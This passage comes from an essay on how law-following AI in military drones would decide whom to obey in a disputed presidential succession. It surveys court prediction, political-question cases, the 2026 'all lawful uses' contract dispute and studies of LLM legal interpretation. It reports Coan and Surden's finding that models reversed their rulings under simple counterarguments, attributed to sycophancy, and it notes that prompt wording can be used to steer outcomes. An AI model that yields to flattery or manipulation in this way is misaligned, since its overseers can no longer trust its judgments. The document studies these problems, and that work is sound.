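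Engineers could avoid this by having the system predict what the court would have decided if nobody had yet acted. But they would still have to choose which facts about the judges it may use. Suppose the best predictor of a justice's vote in the succession dispute is the party of the president who appointed that justice. Using this fact involves no bribery or intimidation, but it is as irrelevant to the meaning of "Officer" as a bribe. If the engineers let the system use it, the system may obey the Speaker because of who won past elections. If they exclude this and every other non-legal influence, the system will be predicting an ideal court that responds only to legal arguments, and it will again have to rely on its own judgment to decide which arguments are better.

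A prediction also lacks a ruling's main virtue, which is that it settles the dispute. Alexander and Schauer want officials to follow courts because a judgment ends the argument. Forecasts don't end it, because the Speaker's lawyers can forecast a win for the Speaker and the Secretary's lawyers a win for the Secretary. If the system gives the Speaker a 55% chance of winning in court, neither the Secretary nor anyone else has a duty to give way because of that estimate.

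### When there is no ruling to follow

*Law-Following AI* argues for law over ethics as a constraint on machines, partly because law has established processes for resolving disputes about its meaning and ethics does not. This comparison is fair in ordinary times. Some moral communities have an authority that settles disputes, as Catholics have the Pope, but it binds only those who accept it. Hart would have said something similar about courts, except that nearly everyone in a stable country accepts them.

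The law has a process for resolving one kind of dispute over command without judges. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the Vice President and a majority of the Cabinet can declare the President unable to serve, and the Vice President takes over. If the President objects, the Vice President and Cabinet have four days to repeat the declaration, and Congress then has 21 days to decide. The President returns unless two thirds of each house side with the Vice President. A machine could follow most of this without any theory of interpretation. But the text is not entirely clear about who is in charge during the four days, and the procedure does not apply to a Speaker and a Secretary of State who both claim a vacant office.

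Outside such procedures, a system that relies on courts can fail because the courts disagree. Lower courts in different parts of the country may give opposite answers, and if the Supreme Court then divides evenly, the ruling under appeal stands without setting a precedent. Two contradictory rulings could therefore remain binding, each in its own region, and the air force has bases in both regions.

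The courts have often not ruled on the question at hand, as with the Speaker's place in the line of succession. *Law-Following AI* concedes that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, and that an agent would find it hard to reason about such rules by predicting what a court would say. The air force also cannot ask a court in advance. The justices declined to answer a list of legal questions from President Washington's government in 1793, and federal courts still refuse to give advice outside a real lawsuit.

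Even willing courts may be too slow. The Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore* the day after it heard argument in December 2000, but that was five weeks after the election. The drones in the resignation case have perhaps an hour. A single judge could issue an emergency order that quickly, but *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that if every system adopts a judge's interpretation as soon as it is issued, one district judge could redirect all of them at once. The Supreme Court's 2025 restriction on nationwide orders by district judges would not remove this danger, because a system built to adopt judicial interpretations might change its behaviour everywhere, whatever the formal reach of the order.

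The article suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. This would be an improvement because claimants could no longer choose a sympathetic judge. Suppose one judge in ten would accept a far-fetched claim to command. A claimant who can choose where to sue will find one of them, but a random panel of three would have a majority of such judges less than 3% of the time. The proposal helps much less when a claim divides the profession. If half the country's judges favour the Speaker and half the Secretary, who commands depends on which judges are drawn.

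The prediction view is weakest when the dispute is about the courts themselves. A claimant may dismiss the judges, appoint new ones or deny that the court has any power over the matter, as South Africa's government did in the 1950s. A machine instructed to predict what the court will say then has to determine which body is the court, and the two claimants will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the other issues.

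### Questions that judges hand back

A court may decline to rule even when it has the time and undisputed authority to do so. Under the political question doctrine, US federal courts leave some constitutional questions to Congress or the President, either because the Constitution assigns the questions to those branches or because judges have no workable standard for answering them.

*Luther v. Borden* (1849) was about two rival governments in Rhode Island. In 1841 the state was still using a royal charter of 1663 as its constitution, and most men without land could not vote. Reformers held a convention without the legislature's permission, put a new constitution to a popular vote and elected Thomas Dorr governor. The charter government declared martial law in 1842. Luther Borden, one of its militiamen, broke into the house of Martin Luther, a Dorr supporter, who sued him for trespass. Borden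 replied that he had been following lawful orders, so the case depended on which government had been lawful.

Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the courts could not decide which government was the lawful one. The Constitution promises every state a republican government, and Taney reasoned that Congress must therefore determine which government is the established one. Congress had authorised the President to send militia to help a state's government against an insurrection, which requires him to decide which side is the government. President John Tyler had backed the charter government, and the courts had to accept his decision. Taney also feared that ruling against the charter government would void every tax, salary and court judgment under it. A state court that found that its own government did not exist would also cease to be a court, because its authority came from that government.

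Taney's solution works for a disputed governorship because someone outside the state can choose between the claimants, but it doesn't work when two people claim the presidency, because it leaves the choice to the office in dispute.

The same is true of *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored President Madison's call-up during the War of 1812, and a court martial fined him $96. Mott argued that there had been no emergency to justify the call. Justice Joseph Story answered that the President alone decides whether an emergency exists, and that the decision is "conclusive upon all other persons". He reasoned that an army would move too late if each member could demand proof first. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, argues that a president could still cite the case to deny that courts may review a finding of insurrection. In 2025, when President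 Trump took control of California's National Guard, a federal appeals court held that judges could review his decision but must be highly deferential. Under Story's rule, a soldier or a drone should not second-guess the President's reasons, but the rule does not help either of them determine which claimant is the President.

In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to review how the Senate had removed a federal judge, Walter Nixon. The Senate had let a committee hear the evidence, and Nixon argued that this did not meet the Constitution's meaning of "try" in the power to try impeachments. The Court reasoned in part that a lawsuit over a president's removal could bring months or years of chaos. American judges faced with the resignation case might therefore refuse to say whether the motion passed, although "two thirds" is a more precise requirement than "try". A system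 that predicts court rulings would then correctly predict that the courts will not answer, but this prediction would not settle whom the system should obey.

### Each branch reads for itself

Some lawyers think the courts should never have had the last word. They support departmentalism, the theory that each branch of government interprets the constitution for itself in doing its own work. Abraham Lincoln made the most famous case for it after the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Lincoln accepted that the judgment bound the parties to the lawsuit, but denied that it bound Congress and the President in everything they did afterwards. He argued in his first inaugural address that if rulings in ordinary lawsuits could permanently fix national policy on vital questions,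 "the people will have ceased to be their own rulers". In 1862 Congress banned slavery in the territories despite the ruling, and Lincoln signed the law.

That episode is a problem for Alexander and Schauer's theory, which implies that the Congress of 1862 should have obeyed *Dred Scott*. They can reply that officials sometimes have a moral duty to defy the law, but Lincoln claimed that the Court had got the law wrong and that other branches were entitled to act on the correct reading. A ruling also ends a dispute only if enough people would rather accept it than fight, and *Dred Scott* did not end the dispute over slavery, since civil war broke out about four years later.

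Michael Stokes Paulsen went further than Lincoln in *The Most Dangerous Branch* (1994). In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution outranks acts of Congress, so judges must refuse to apply a statute that violates it. Paulsen pointed out that the Constitution also outranks the acts of judges. By the same reasoning, a President who has sworn to defend it must refuse to carry out a judgment that violates it, even as it applies to the parties in the case. He thought this was less dangerous than it sounds because the other branches can resist a President who abuses the power, just as the President can resist them. The argument from *Marbury* is a good one. Most of the reply to it is that, in practice, a citizen who wins a case against the government gains very little if no judgment is final until the President agrees with it.

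Departmentalism can at least explain why a machine in the executive branch might have to follow someone other than a court. *Law-Following AI* notes that the President can issue interpretations of law that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Attorney General and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. An executive order of February 2025 told federal employees not to advance a legal position that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. The article leaves open whether a statute requiring law-following AI would unlawfully intrude on this power. If it would, a President could make the drones treat an order as lawful by first issuing an opinion that it was; otherwise, the drones could refuse an order that the government's own lawyers had approved.

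In the succession dispute, the power to issue binding legal opinions is contested, as is command of the air force. On the first evening, the Speaker and the Secretary could each issue an opinion about what "Officer" means. Each would conclude that he or she was acting President, and the opinion would be binding if that were true. The Attorney General could not break the tie, because the acting President can dismiss the Attorney General, and the two claimants would give different instructions.

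### How showdowns end

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule studied disagreements between branches of government that no court settles. *Constitutional Showdowns* (2008) defines a showdown as a disagreement between branches over their powers that ends when one gives way, at least in part, and so creates a precedent. A branch gives way when it expects to lose, usually because the public or other officials support its rival. Later officials treat the outcome as the rule.

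One rule of presidential succession was established this way. When President William Henry Harrison died in 1841, the Constitution did not make clear whether Vice President Tyler became President or only exercised the President's powers. Tyler took the oath and insisted on the full title. Some members of Congress objected, but both houses voted to address him as President. Every later vice president in that position relied on Tyler's example, until the Twenty-fifth Amendment added the rule to the Constitution's text in 1967.

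Posner and Vermeule weigh the harm of a showdown now against the benefit of a clearer rule later, and conclude that a country can have too few showdowns as well as too many. Their account also suggests why some disputes end in a fight. If both sides knew who would win, the weaker would normally give way at the start. Economists explain strikes and lawsuits in much the same way. Suppose control of the government is worth 100 to each claimant, and each would lose 8 by fighting, whoever wins. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects to gain 52 by fighting. Together they expect 104, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. If each instead puts its chance at 55%, each expects to gain 47, which leaves room for a deal.

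This makes it especially dangerous to keep an automated force's reading of the law secret. If the Speaker and the Secretary both believe the drones will obey them, both will be too confident to compromise. If the government had published the system's reading of the succession clause years earlier, one of them would have known that the drones would obey the other, and that would probably have prevented a fight on the night of the attack. But whoever chose the reading would have settled a constitutional question that Congress and the courts had left open. And a claimant who knows the answer in advance, and dislikes it, has time to recruit human units or change the software.

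The theory describes disputes between institutions that expect to go on dealing with each other. A Congress that loses a showdown over war powers is still Congress and can try again. A claimant who loses the presidency may lose everything, and may go to prison, and so has less reason to give way. Posner and Vermeule also do not claim that the winner had the better legal argument. Their theory helps predict who will command, but using it to determine who lawfully commands leads back to the view that success decides the question.

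### What "all lawful purposes" rules out

In 2026 the US military tried to make the law the only limit on how it uses AI. On January 9 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

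Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, stressed how widely the department already used Claude and accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted, partly because Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". On that view, a use could be lawful only because legislators had never imagined it, which is the same problem as Hart's electric toy car on a much larger scale.

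The government's case was about who decides. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in a post quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses. This serious point resembles Story's in *Martin v. Mott*, but it assumes that somebody can tell which uses are lawful.

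*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that a contract that allows any lawful use excludes very little in national security. Few statutes limit which weapons the military may use, and none concerns AI. The Constitution is vague, no court has applied it to autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department can rewrite its own regulations. A use that is only arguably illegal would not breach the contract, and lawyers can usually find an argument that a use is legal. The essay gives the example of drones waiting near foreign capitals with orders to kill a country's leader if they calculate that this would serve American interests. Its author thinks this should be illegal but that the department could make a respectable case that it is legal. Getting a ruling would be difficult, because it is unclear who could sue before an attack, and afterwards the courts might decline to rule on the grounds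 that it is a political question.

OpenAI accepted the department's phrase "for all lawful purposes" in its contract, which it quotes in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, but added limits. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, that clause forbids nothing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) also disputes OpenAI's claim that the contract locks in the law as it stood at signing. If that claim is wrong, the department could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI's other safeguards depend less on the law. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and uses its own software to check that nobody crosses its red lines. But where a red line refers to the law,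 OpenAI has to interpret the law to check whether anyone has crossed it.

The lawsuits that followed have not clarified the phrase. The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged this in two courts under two statutes. On August 27 the California court ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's action under the other statute by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and by November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would,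 because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A machine that had to predict "the court" would first have to choose between the panel, the full court and the Supreme Court.

Both cases are about whether the government could penalise a supplier. Neither required the judges to decide which military uses of AI are lawful, so after months of litigation there is still almost no case law on that question for a machine to learn from. A contract that limited the drones to lawful purposes would give even less guidance in a dispute over command, because the Speaker and the Secretary would both accept it and each would regard only their own orders as lawful.

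## The view that a fixed interpretive method can supply the answer

A government could go beyond a promise of "lawful purposes" and also specify how its machines must interpret the law. Years before any attack, Congress might pass a statute requiring every armed AI system to read the Constitution according to its ordinary meaning. If the Speaker and the Secretary of State both sent orders, the system would use that method to choose between them.

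This could be worth doing even if Congress chose an imperfect method. Lawyers for both parties could run the system on the succession clause in advance, so neither claimant would have much reason to gamble on the drones. People could also read the choice and criticize it, which they cannot do with an unwritten preference that a model picked up in training. Anthropic already publishes a constitution for Claude, which combines a few firm prohibitions, such as a ban on help with mass-casualty weapons, with much broader principles. *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (Dorf on Law, 2026), by the constitutional scholar Michael Dorf, compares it with the US Constitution and examines the company's reasons for preferring principles to rules.

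Textualists hold that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words and add nothing of their own. If a machine could find that meaning more reliably than a person, a textualist would have little reason to prefer the person. According to The New Digest's *AI and the Law*, Jack Kieffaber argues that a textualist must therefore approve of "Judge.AI", a machine that replaces human judgment in applying statutes.

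### Three designs

Congress or a developer could fix the answer in advance in at least three ways:

- A named method tells the machine how to read, for example by ordinary meaning, and leaves the reading to the machine.
- An ordered list of tie-breaking rules might begin with any final judgment of the Supreme Court. If there is none, the machine follows an act of Congress that no court has struck down. If no such act settles the matter, it obeys whoever held the office before the dispute began.
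- A bare list ranks the people or posts that may give orders, and the machine obeys the highest one available without reading any law.

A named interpretive method requires the most interpretation during a crisis. A bare list requires the least, but it is also the least able to handle events its drafters did not foresee.

### How much instructions reduce disagreement

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better instructions make AI interpreters agree. The study took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and reworded them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Language models then read real conversations between people and a chatbot, taken from the WildChat collection, and each model answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied with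 a rule.

The team measured disagreement by Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread. If a share *p* of the interpreters answers yes and the rest answer no, the disagreement is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This measure is 0 when the interpreters all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five judges gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

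The first panel consisted of five open-weight models with no guidance on how to interpret the rules. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel split most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so the models may have differed over whether a reply that never mentions it complies. On average, each model also leaned towards broad readings that serve a rule's purpose. A developer who specifies no method therefore still gets a model that leans towards purpose, which might favour the Secretary in the succession dispute.

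One remedy was to constrain the interpretation. The team took the five rules that divided the panel most and had the models judge 5,000 conversations, first without guidance and then under each of 12 instructions. One instruction required a narrow reading of the words and another a broad reading of the purpose. The other ten came from traditional canons of interpretation, such as the one that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. The best instruction for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. On the equality rule, it fell from 0.81 to 0.55. But no instruction was best for every rule. Reading by purpose tied with one other instruction as the most helpful on a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but made no real difference on a rule about preferring human control.

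The other remedy was to refine the rules. A single model played 12 interpreters by following each of the 12 instructions in turn, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules on which they disagreed most. In one version, the smaller model proposed ten rewrites at a time and the team kept whichever caused the least disagreement. In the other, the team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for producing agreement and for staying close to the original wording. The best rewrites cut disagreement by 72% to 95% on the same 5,000 conversations. The disagreement score for the rule on threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A lone dissenter among 12 interpreters gives a score of 0.41, so the drop is roughly equivalent to going from one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in 8% of them.

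### Agreement is not correctness

The rewriting probably worked so well partly because it changed what the rules required. A duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A recipe for soup satisfies the new rule, but a strict judge might say it fails the old one because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had survived. They were less happy with a rewrite of the rule on long-term risks to humanity. It required every response to include a song or rhyme that promotes safety, and interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what a rule's author intended, and they recommend that people review the rewrites.

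Anthropic can rewrite its own rules, but a company that supplies drones cannot amend Article II. Suppose the company's engineers changed "Officer" to "officer, including the Speaker" in the drones' copy of the Constitution. Every drone would then apply the succession clause the same way, but only because the engineers had decided the dispute.

Restricting interpretive methods leaves the text unchanged, but it does not always reduce disagreement. The succession dispute is a counterexample to He and colleagues' reasoning that disagreement cannot rise when fewer methods are allowed. The four lawyers advising the air force split three to one, which gives a disagreement score of 0.81. If Congress allowed only original meaning and purpose, the two remaining lawyers would split evenly and the score would rise to 1. Disagreement is certain to disappear only if Congress allows a single method and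 everybody applies it the same way.

There is also no independent standard for checking which interpretive method is right. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how AI models interpret contracts, cites the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg, who argued that without an agreed criterion "it is indeterminate which theory of interpretation is correct".

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, show how easily researchers can mistake agreement for accuracy. An earlier survey had asked 2,800 English speakers whether things such as bicycles and ambulances were vehicles. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried several ways of putting the question to ChatGPT and settled on asking it to estimate how many of the survey's participants would have said yes. Its estimates came reasonably close to the survey results. Pruss and Allen object that the researchers had chosen the answer they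 considered correct and then designed a question that reproduced it, so they had not discovered anything about meaning. Engineers could do the same with the succession clause by adjusting the prompt until the machine named the claimant they expected.

### Where the judgment goes

*Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden 2025) makes the general objection to this approach. Its "law of conservation of judgment" holds that people can move moral and political judgment around in constitutional interpretation but cannot get rid of it. When a judge hands a question to a machine, the contested choices pass to whoever picks the model, words the prompt and supplies the materials.

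*AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a shorter version of their article, gives a simple example. The Third Amendment says that no "Soldier" may be quartered in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. The authors asked two AI models whether it stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT said no, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. A judge who consulted only one model would have chosen a method of interpretation without noticing.

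In 2024 they also ran a small simulation with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models. They asked each model to act as a Supreme Court Justice and decide two questions the Court had recently faced: whether all bans on elective abortion before fetal viability are unconstitutional, and whether to overrule the precedent that let universities consider race in admissions.

When given no interpretive method, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They did the same when told to decide as liberal justices who let the Constitution's meaning develop over time. When told only that they were committed to the Constitution's original public meaning, they overruled both precedents.

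A longer prompt described the same method more fully. Under this description, original meaning is often unclear and counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, judges may consider precedent, constitutional structure and moral reasoning. With this prompt, both models went back to protecting abortion rights, so two descriptions of one method produced opposite answers on abortion. The article gives conflicting accounts of what the models decided on affirmative action. If Congress ordered machines to follow "original public meaning" without further detail, the engineer who wrote the prompt might determine who commands them.

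Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could produce, and both models reversed themselves on all eight prompts. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They describe the simulation as an illustration and not a robust experiment, and it cannot show whether the models were flattering the user or responding to the arguments. Either way, such a system would be dangerous in control of weapons, because command of the drones would shift between the Speaker and the Secretary depending on whose lawyers had contacted it last.

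*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on questions of ordinary meaning. Although newer models may be harder to manipulate, it still found that slight changes to a question's format could produce wildly different conclusions. It adds that parties with an interest in the outcome could exploit this.

Better engineering might make a model stable, but rules of interpretation would still need interpreting, as Hart pointed out. One instruction in the study by He and colleagues is to give each word its everyday meaning "unless the context clearly calls for a technical or specialized sense". The Amars and their critics disagree about whether the Constitution calls for a technical sense of "Officer". A model would have to settle that dispute before it could apply the instruction to that word.

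Human judges have the same difficulty. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court decided whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. Jotwell's *Two Ways to Be Bound* points out that three opinions all claimed to follow the law's original public meaning but reached opposite conclusions. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for the same thing, so the firing depends on the man's sex. Justice Samuel Alito objected that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the law that way.

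Pruss and Allen trace this split to a disagreement about which context matters, which they say no empirical method can settle. They accept that judges would become more consistent if they all gave the same model the same prompt. But they argue that the bias would then come from the model's developers instead of the judges, and would be harder to see. Without a common prompt, they expect "LLM-shopping", in which judges try different models and wordings until they get the answer they want.

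These arguments are a good reply to the claim that a machine's reading of the law is neutral, but they are much weaker against Congress fixing the method, because the purpose of the proposal is to move the judgment to Congress. Congress would make in public, years in advance, a choice that an engineer might otherwise make privately or a machine might make in an hour. Coan and Surden themselves say that the choice between people and machines is always comparative.

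### Choosing before anyone knows who will gain

Defenders of a fixed method can add that choosing it before the crisis is fairer than choosing it during the crisis. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society as if behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. In an experiment that He and colleagues mention, choosing rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them made people more concerned about fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off. Anyone who chooses a method on the night of the attack knows that reading by purpose helps the Secretary, whereas nobody choosing ten years earlier could have known which party would hold either post.

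Choosing before an emergency is not always enough. There was no emergency in 1792, but everyone in Congress knew that the Secretary of State was Jefferson. Congress could, for example, delay the rule until after the next two presidential elections. Even then, a party that usually wins the House and loses the presidency would have a reason to prefer the Speaker. Pruss and Allen also note that people still associate textualism mainly with conservative judges, so Democrats might not regard it as neutral however early Congress chose it.

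People who make a choice before a crisis don't know what the crisis will look like, which makes their choice fairer but also less informed. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart warns that rigid definitions settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark". For example, a Congress that told machines to obey the next person in the statutory line of succession might not have imagined a Speaker whom the police suspected of arranging the attack.

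Hart also thought that on some matters, having one easily recognised rule is more important than having the best one. Which side of the road to drive on is an example. Command of an army is partly like this, since a split command is so dangerous. But unlike drivers, who do not mind which side they use, the Speaker and the Secretary each want a particular answer.

### Methods and tie-breakers on the night of the attack

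The answer depends first on which interpretive method is chosen, since interpreting by purpose favours the Secretary and the other methods favour the Speaker. If Congress chose original meaning, the machine would also need rules on whether the Convention's secret drafts count as evidence and how many readers must have shared a meaning for it to be settled.

This could matter a lot under the simulation's 75% threshold. Nobody polled the public about the word "Officer", but the House vote of February 10, 1792, in which 59% of members preferred the Secretary of State to the legislators, might serve as a very crude substitute. Even if every member had voted solely on the word's meaning, neither reading would have reached 75%. The machine could then consider structure, which favours the Secretary, and precedent, which may favour the Speaker if it includes two centuries of practice. Dorf's complaint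 that original meaning leaves contested questions open seems fair here.

An ordered list of tie-breaking rules does better. Under the example list, the machine finds no Supreme Court judgment on the question, but it finds an act of Congress that puts the Speaker next in line and that no court has struck down. It obeys the Speaker at once, without deciding what "Officer" means. But the drafters could have added a higher rule that the machine must ignore any statute that violates the Constitution. That rule also sounds reasonable, and it would require the machine to interpret "Officer". By leaving it out, the drafters have in effect chosen the Speaker.

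Ranking the canons of interpretation would have a similar effect. The canon that treats a change of wording as a sign of a change in meaning helps the Speaker, because the succession clause omits "of the United States". The canon that requires a reading to fit the whole document helps the Secretary. The ranking would probably determine who commands.

In the resignation case, there is no court judgment and no statute about unread letters, so the drones apply the last rule and obey the president. Like the Privy Council's rule, this one has the drawback of favouring the president even after a valid removal. A president who knew this would have a strong reason to stop any court from ruling.

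### A list of commanders

A bare list of successors seems to avoid these problems. If it puts the Speaker directly after the Vice President, the drones follow the Speaker's orders, and if it leaves the Speaker out, they follow the Secretary's. Legal arguments cannot change the result, because the software does not take them as input.

For the same reason, the software is no longer making a legal judgment. If the Supreme Court had struck down the Speaker's place in the line of succession that morning, the drones would still obey the Speaker until somebody edited the list. Pruss and Allen point out that a judge who decided a case by tossing a coin would keep all personal bias out of the result, but would not be doing a judge's job. Following a bare list is more predictable than tossing a coin, but it no more involves deciding whether the Speaker is an "Officer".

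Even with a bare list, if it ranks posts instead of people, the software still has to establish who holds each post, which is the whole dispute in the resignation case. Engineers could remove this doubt by having the drones obey whoever holds a particular cryptographic key. The software could then verify any order in a fraction of a second, but the drones would also obey a thief who stole the key.

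People can also challenge the list itself. The 1947 Act is already almost a bare list, and the Speaker and the Secretary agree on how it ranks them. They dispute whether Congress had the power to include the Speaker. A separate list for the drones would raise the same question. If a developer or a general wrote it, the losing claimant could object that neither has authority to choose the commander in chief. If Congress wrote it, the claimant could object that the Constitution gives command to whoever lawfully acts as President, and that Congress cannot give it to anyone else by programming a drone. The list would be valid only if it named the person already entitled to command. To determine whether it did, a court would have to decide what "Officer" means.

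## The view that a machine should report degrees of belief

A machine with a fixed method or a list of commanders has to name somebody, even when lawyers disagree. Anne Gardner built a program that could leave a question unanswered, and published a book on it in 1987. Gardner (1983) wrote in *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* that the program aimed to separate questions it had enough information to resolve from those "that competent lawyers could argue either way".

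### A program that marked the hard questions

The program covered one small area of law, how an offer and an acceptance make a contract. In its main example, a buyer telegraphs a salt merchant, "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt?" (hundredweight), and the seller wires back to accept. The buyer mails a purchase order with different payment terms, gets a cheaper quote the same day, and wires the seller to ignore the order. The wire arrives a day before the order. Whether they have a contract depends on several doubtful points, starting with whether the first telegram was an offer or only an inquiry.

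Gardner's program used a map of possible legal situations, such as "offer pending" and "contract exists", and of the events that lead from one to another. It applied definitions written as if-then rules to decide whether an event had occurred. If two rules gave opposite results, it marked the question as hard. If a rule depended on a general term that no other rule defined, it compared the facts with stored examples of things the term does and does not cover. It answered the questions that the rules or examples settled and left the others to people.

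Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* describes the program's output as an analysis instead of an answer, in the form of a tree with a branch for each way of resolving a hard question. For the first telegram, the program found eight possible analyses, some of them silly, and merged them into two: either the buyer had made an offer, or there was no offer because the terms were too uncertain or the buyer had not seemed ready to be bound. By the last telegram, the tree had nine endpoints.

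The succession dispute would produce a smaller tree. If "Officer" includes legislators, the Speaker commands the air force. If it does not, the Secretary of State commands, provided the Cabinet list survives without the provisions on legislators. If the list fails too, nobody commands.

Gardner also planned a further stage that would know enough to resolve the questions on which lawyers could reasonably disagree. In *Critical note*, a review of the book, Susskind reports that she had not built this stage and agrees with her that it would need much more research. He also doubts that her way of spotting hard questions would work in larger branches of law. Another weakness was that the facts had to be translated into a formal language by hand, by someone who could settle a hard question without noticing. In the resignation case, anyone who entered the six letter-writers as "former members" would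 have decided that the president was removed before the program even started.

Language models can read the telegrams directly, which removes the need for the translator. Gardner's definition of a hard question as one on which experts genuinely disagree is still a problem, because it doesn't distinguish a question that has no answer from one whose answer nobody has found.

### Adding up the methods

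A tree shows where lawyers disagree but not how strong each side is. One way to measure this is to treat the interpretive methods as rival hypotheses about how to find the law. Let *w* be the probability that a method is the correct one, and *s* the probability that the Speaker commands if it is. Belief in the Speaker's claim is then the sum over all the methods:

belief = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃

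The weights must add up to 1. For simplicity, the table treats ordinary and original meaning as one method, reading the words. The support figures are illustrative but roughly match the strengths of the arguments.

| Method | Support for the Speaker | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and structure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Established practice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
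| Reading the words | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Belief in the Speaker** | | **0.51** | **0.43** |

With the first weights, the sum is 0.15 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.51, which puts the Speaker slightly ahead. With the second, it is 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.43, which puts the Secretary ahead. Both calculations use the same clause, votes and precedents. If the other two methods keep their three-to-two ratio from the first set, the Secretary leads once the weight on purpose exceeds about 52%. No statute or judgment establishes whether that weight should be above or below 52%.

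Even with equal weights, the result depends on how one counts the methods. Three equal weights give the Speaker 0.57. If purpose and structure count as separate methods, each with support of 0.3, four equal weights give the Speaker exactly 0.5.

The formula also assumes that one of the methods is correct. In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) explicitly makes the same assumption about theories of how judges should decide cases. If the law makes no method correct, the weights only show how much somebody trusts each method and are not probabilities of anything.

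Cox asks what conscientious judges should do when they know the facts and the law but doubt their own theory of judging. Cox rejects simply following the theory they think most likely to be right, because another theory may be right and because a mistake may be worse under one theory than under another. If only fit with past law matters, choosing the wrong one of two close-fitting options may do little harm, but if justice matters too, it may do a great deal.

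Suppose the system's degree of belief that the Speaker's claim is right is 0.51. Wrongly obeying the Speaker does 10 units of harm, judged by purpose, because it lets Congress supply the head of the executive. Wrongly obeying the Secretary does 4 units, judged by established practice. The expected harm of obeying the Speaker is 0.49 × 10, or 4.9, and the expected harm of obeying the Secretary is 0.51 × 4, or about 2. On these figures the system should obey the Secretary even though the Speaker's claim is more likely to be right.

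But the 10 and the 4 come from different theories, which share no unit of harm. If a unit on the first scale is worth only a third of a unit on the second, the 4.9 falls to about 1.6 and the system should obey the Speaker. Cox offers no solution to this problem and reports that some moral philosophers think none exists.

Even so, the argument counts against building a single method into a machine. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that a fixed objective can prevent a machine from accounting for doubts about that objective. Suppose two responses to an order are equally lawful under the built-in method, but one of them is unlawful under every other plausible method. A machine that gave those other methods any weight would avoid that response, but a machine with only the built-in method would have no reason to.

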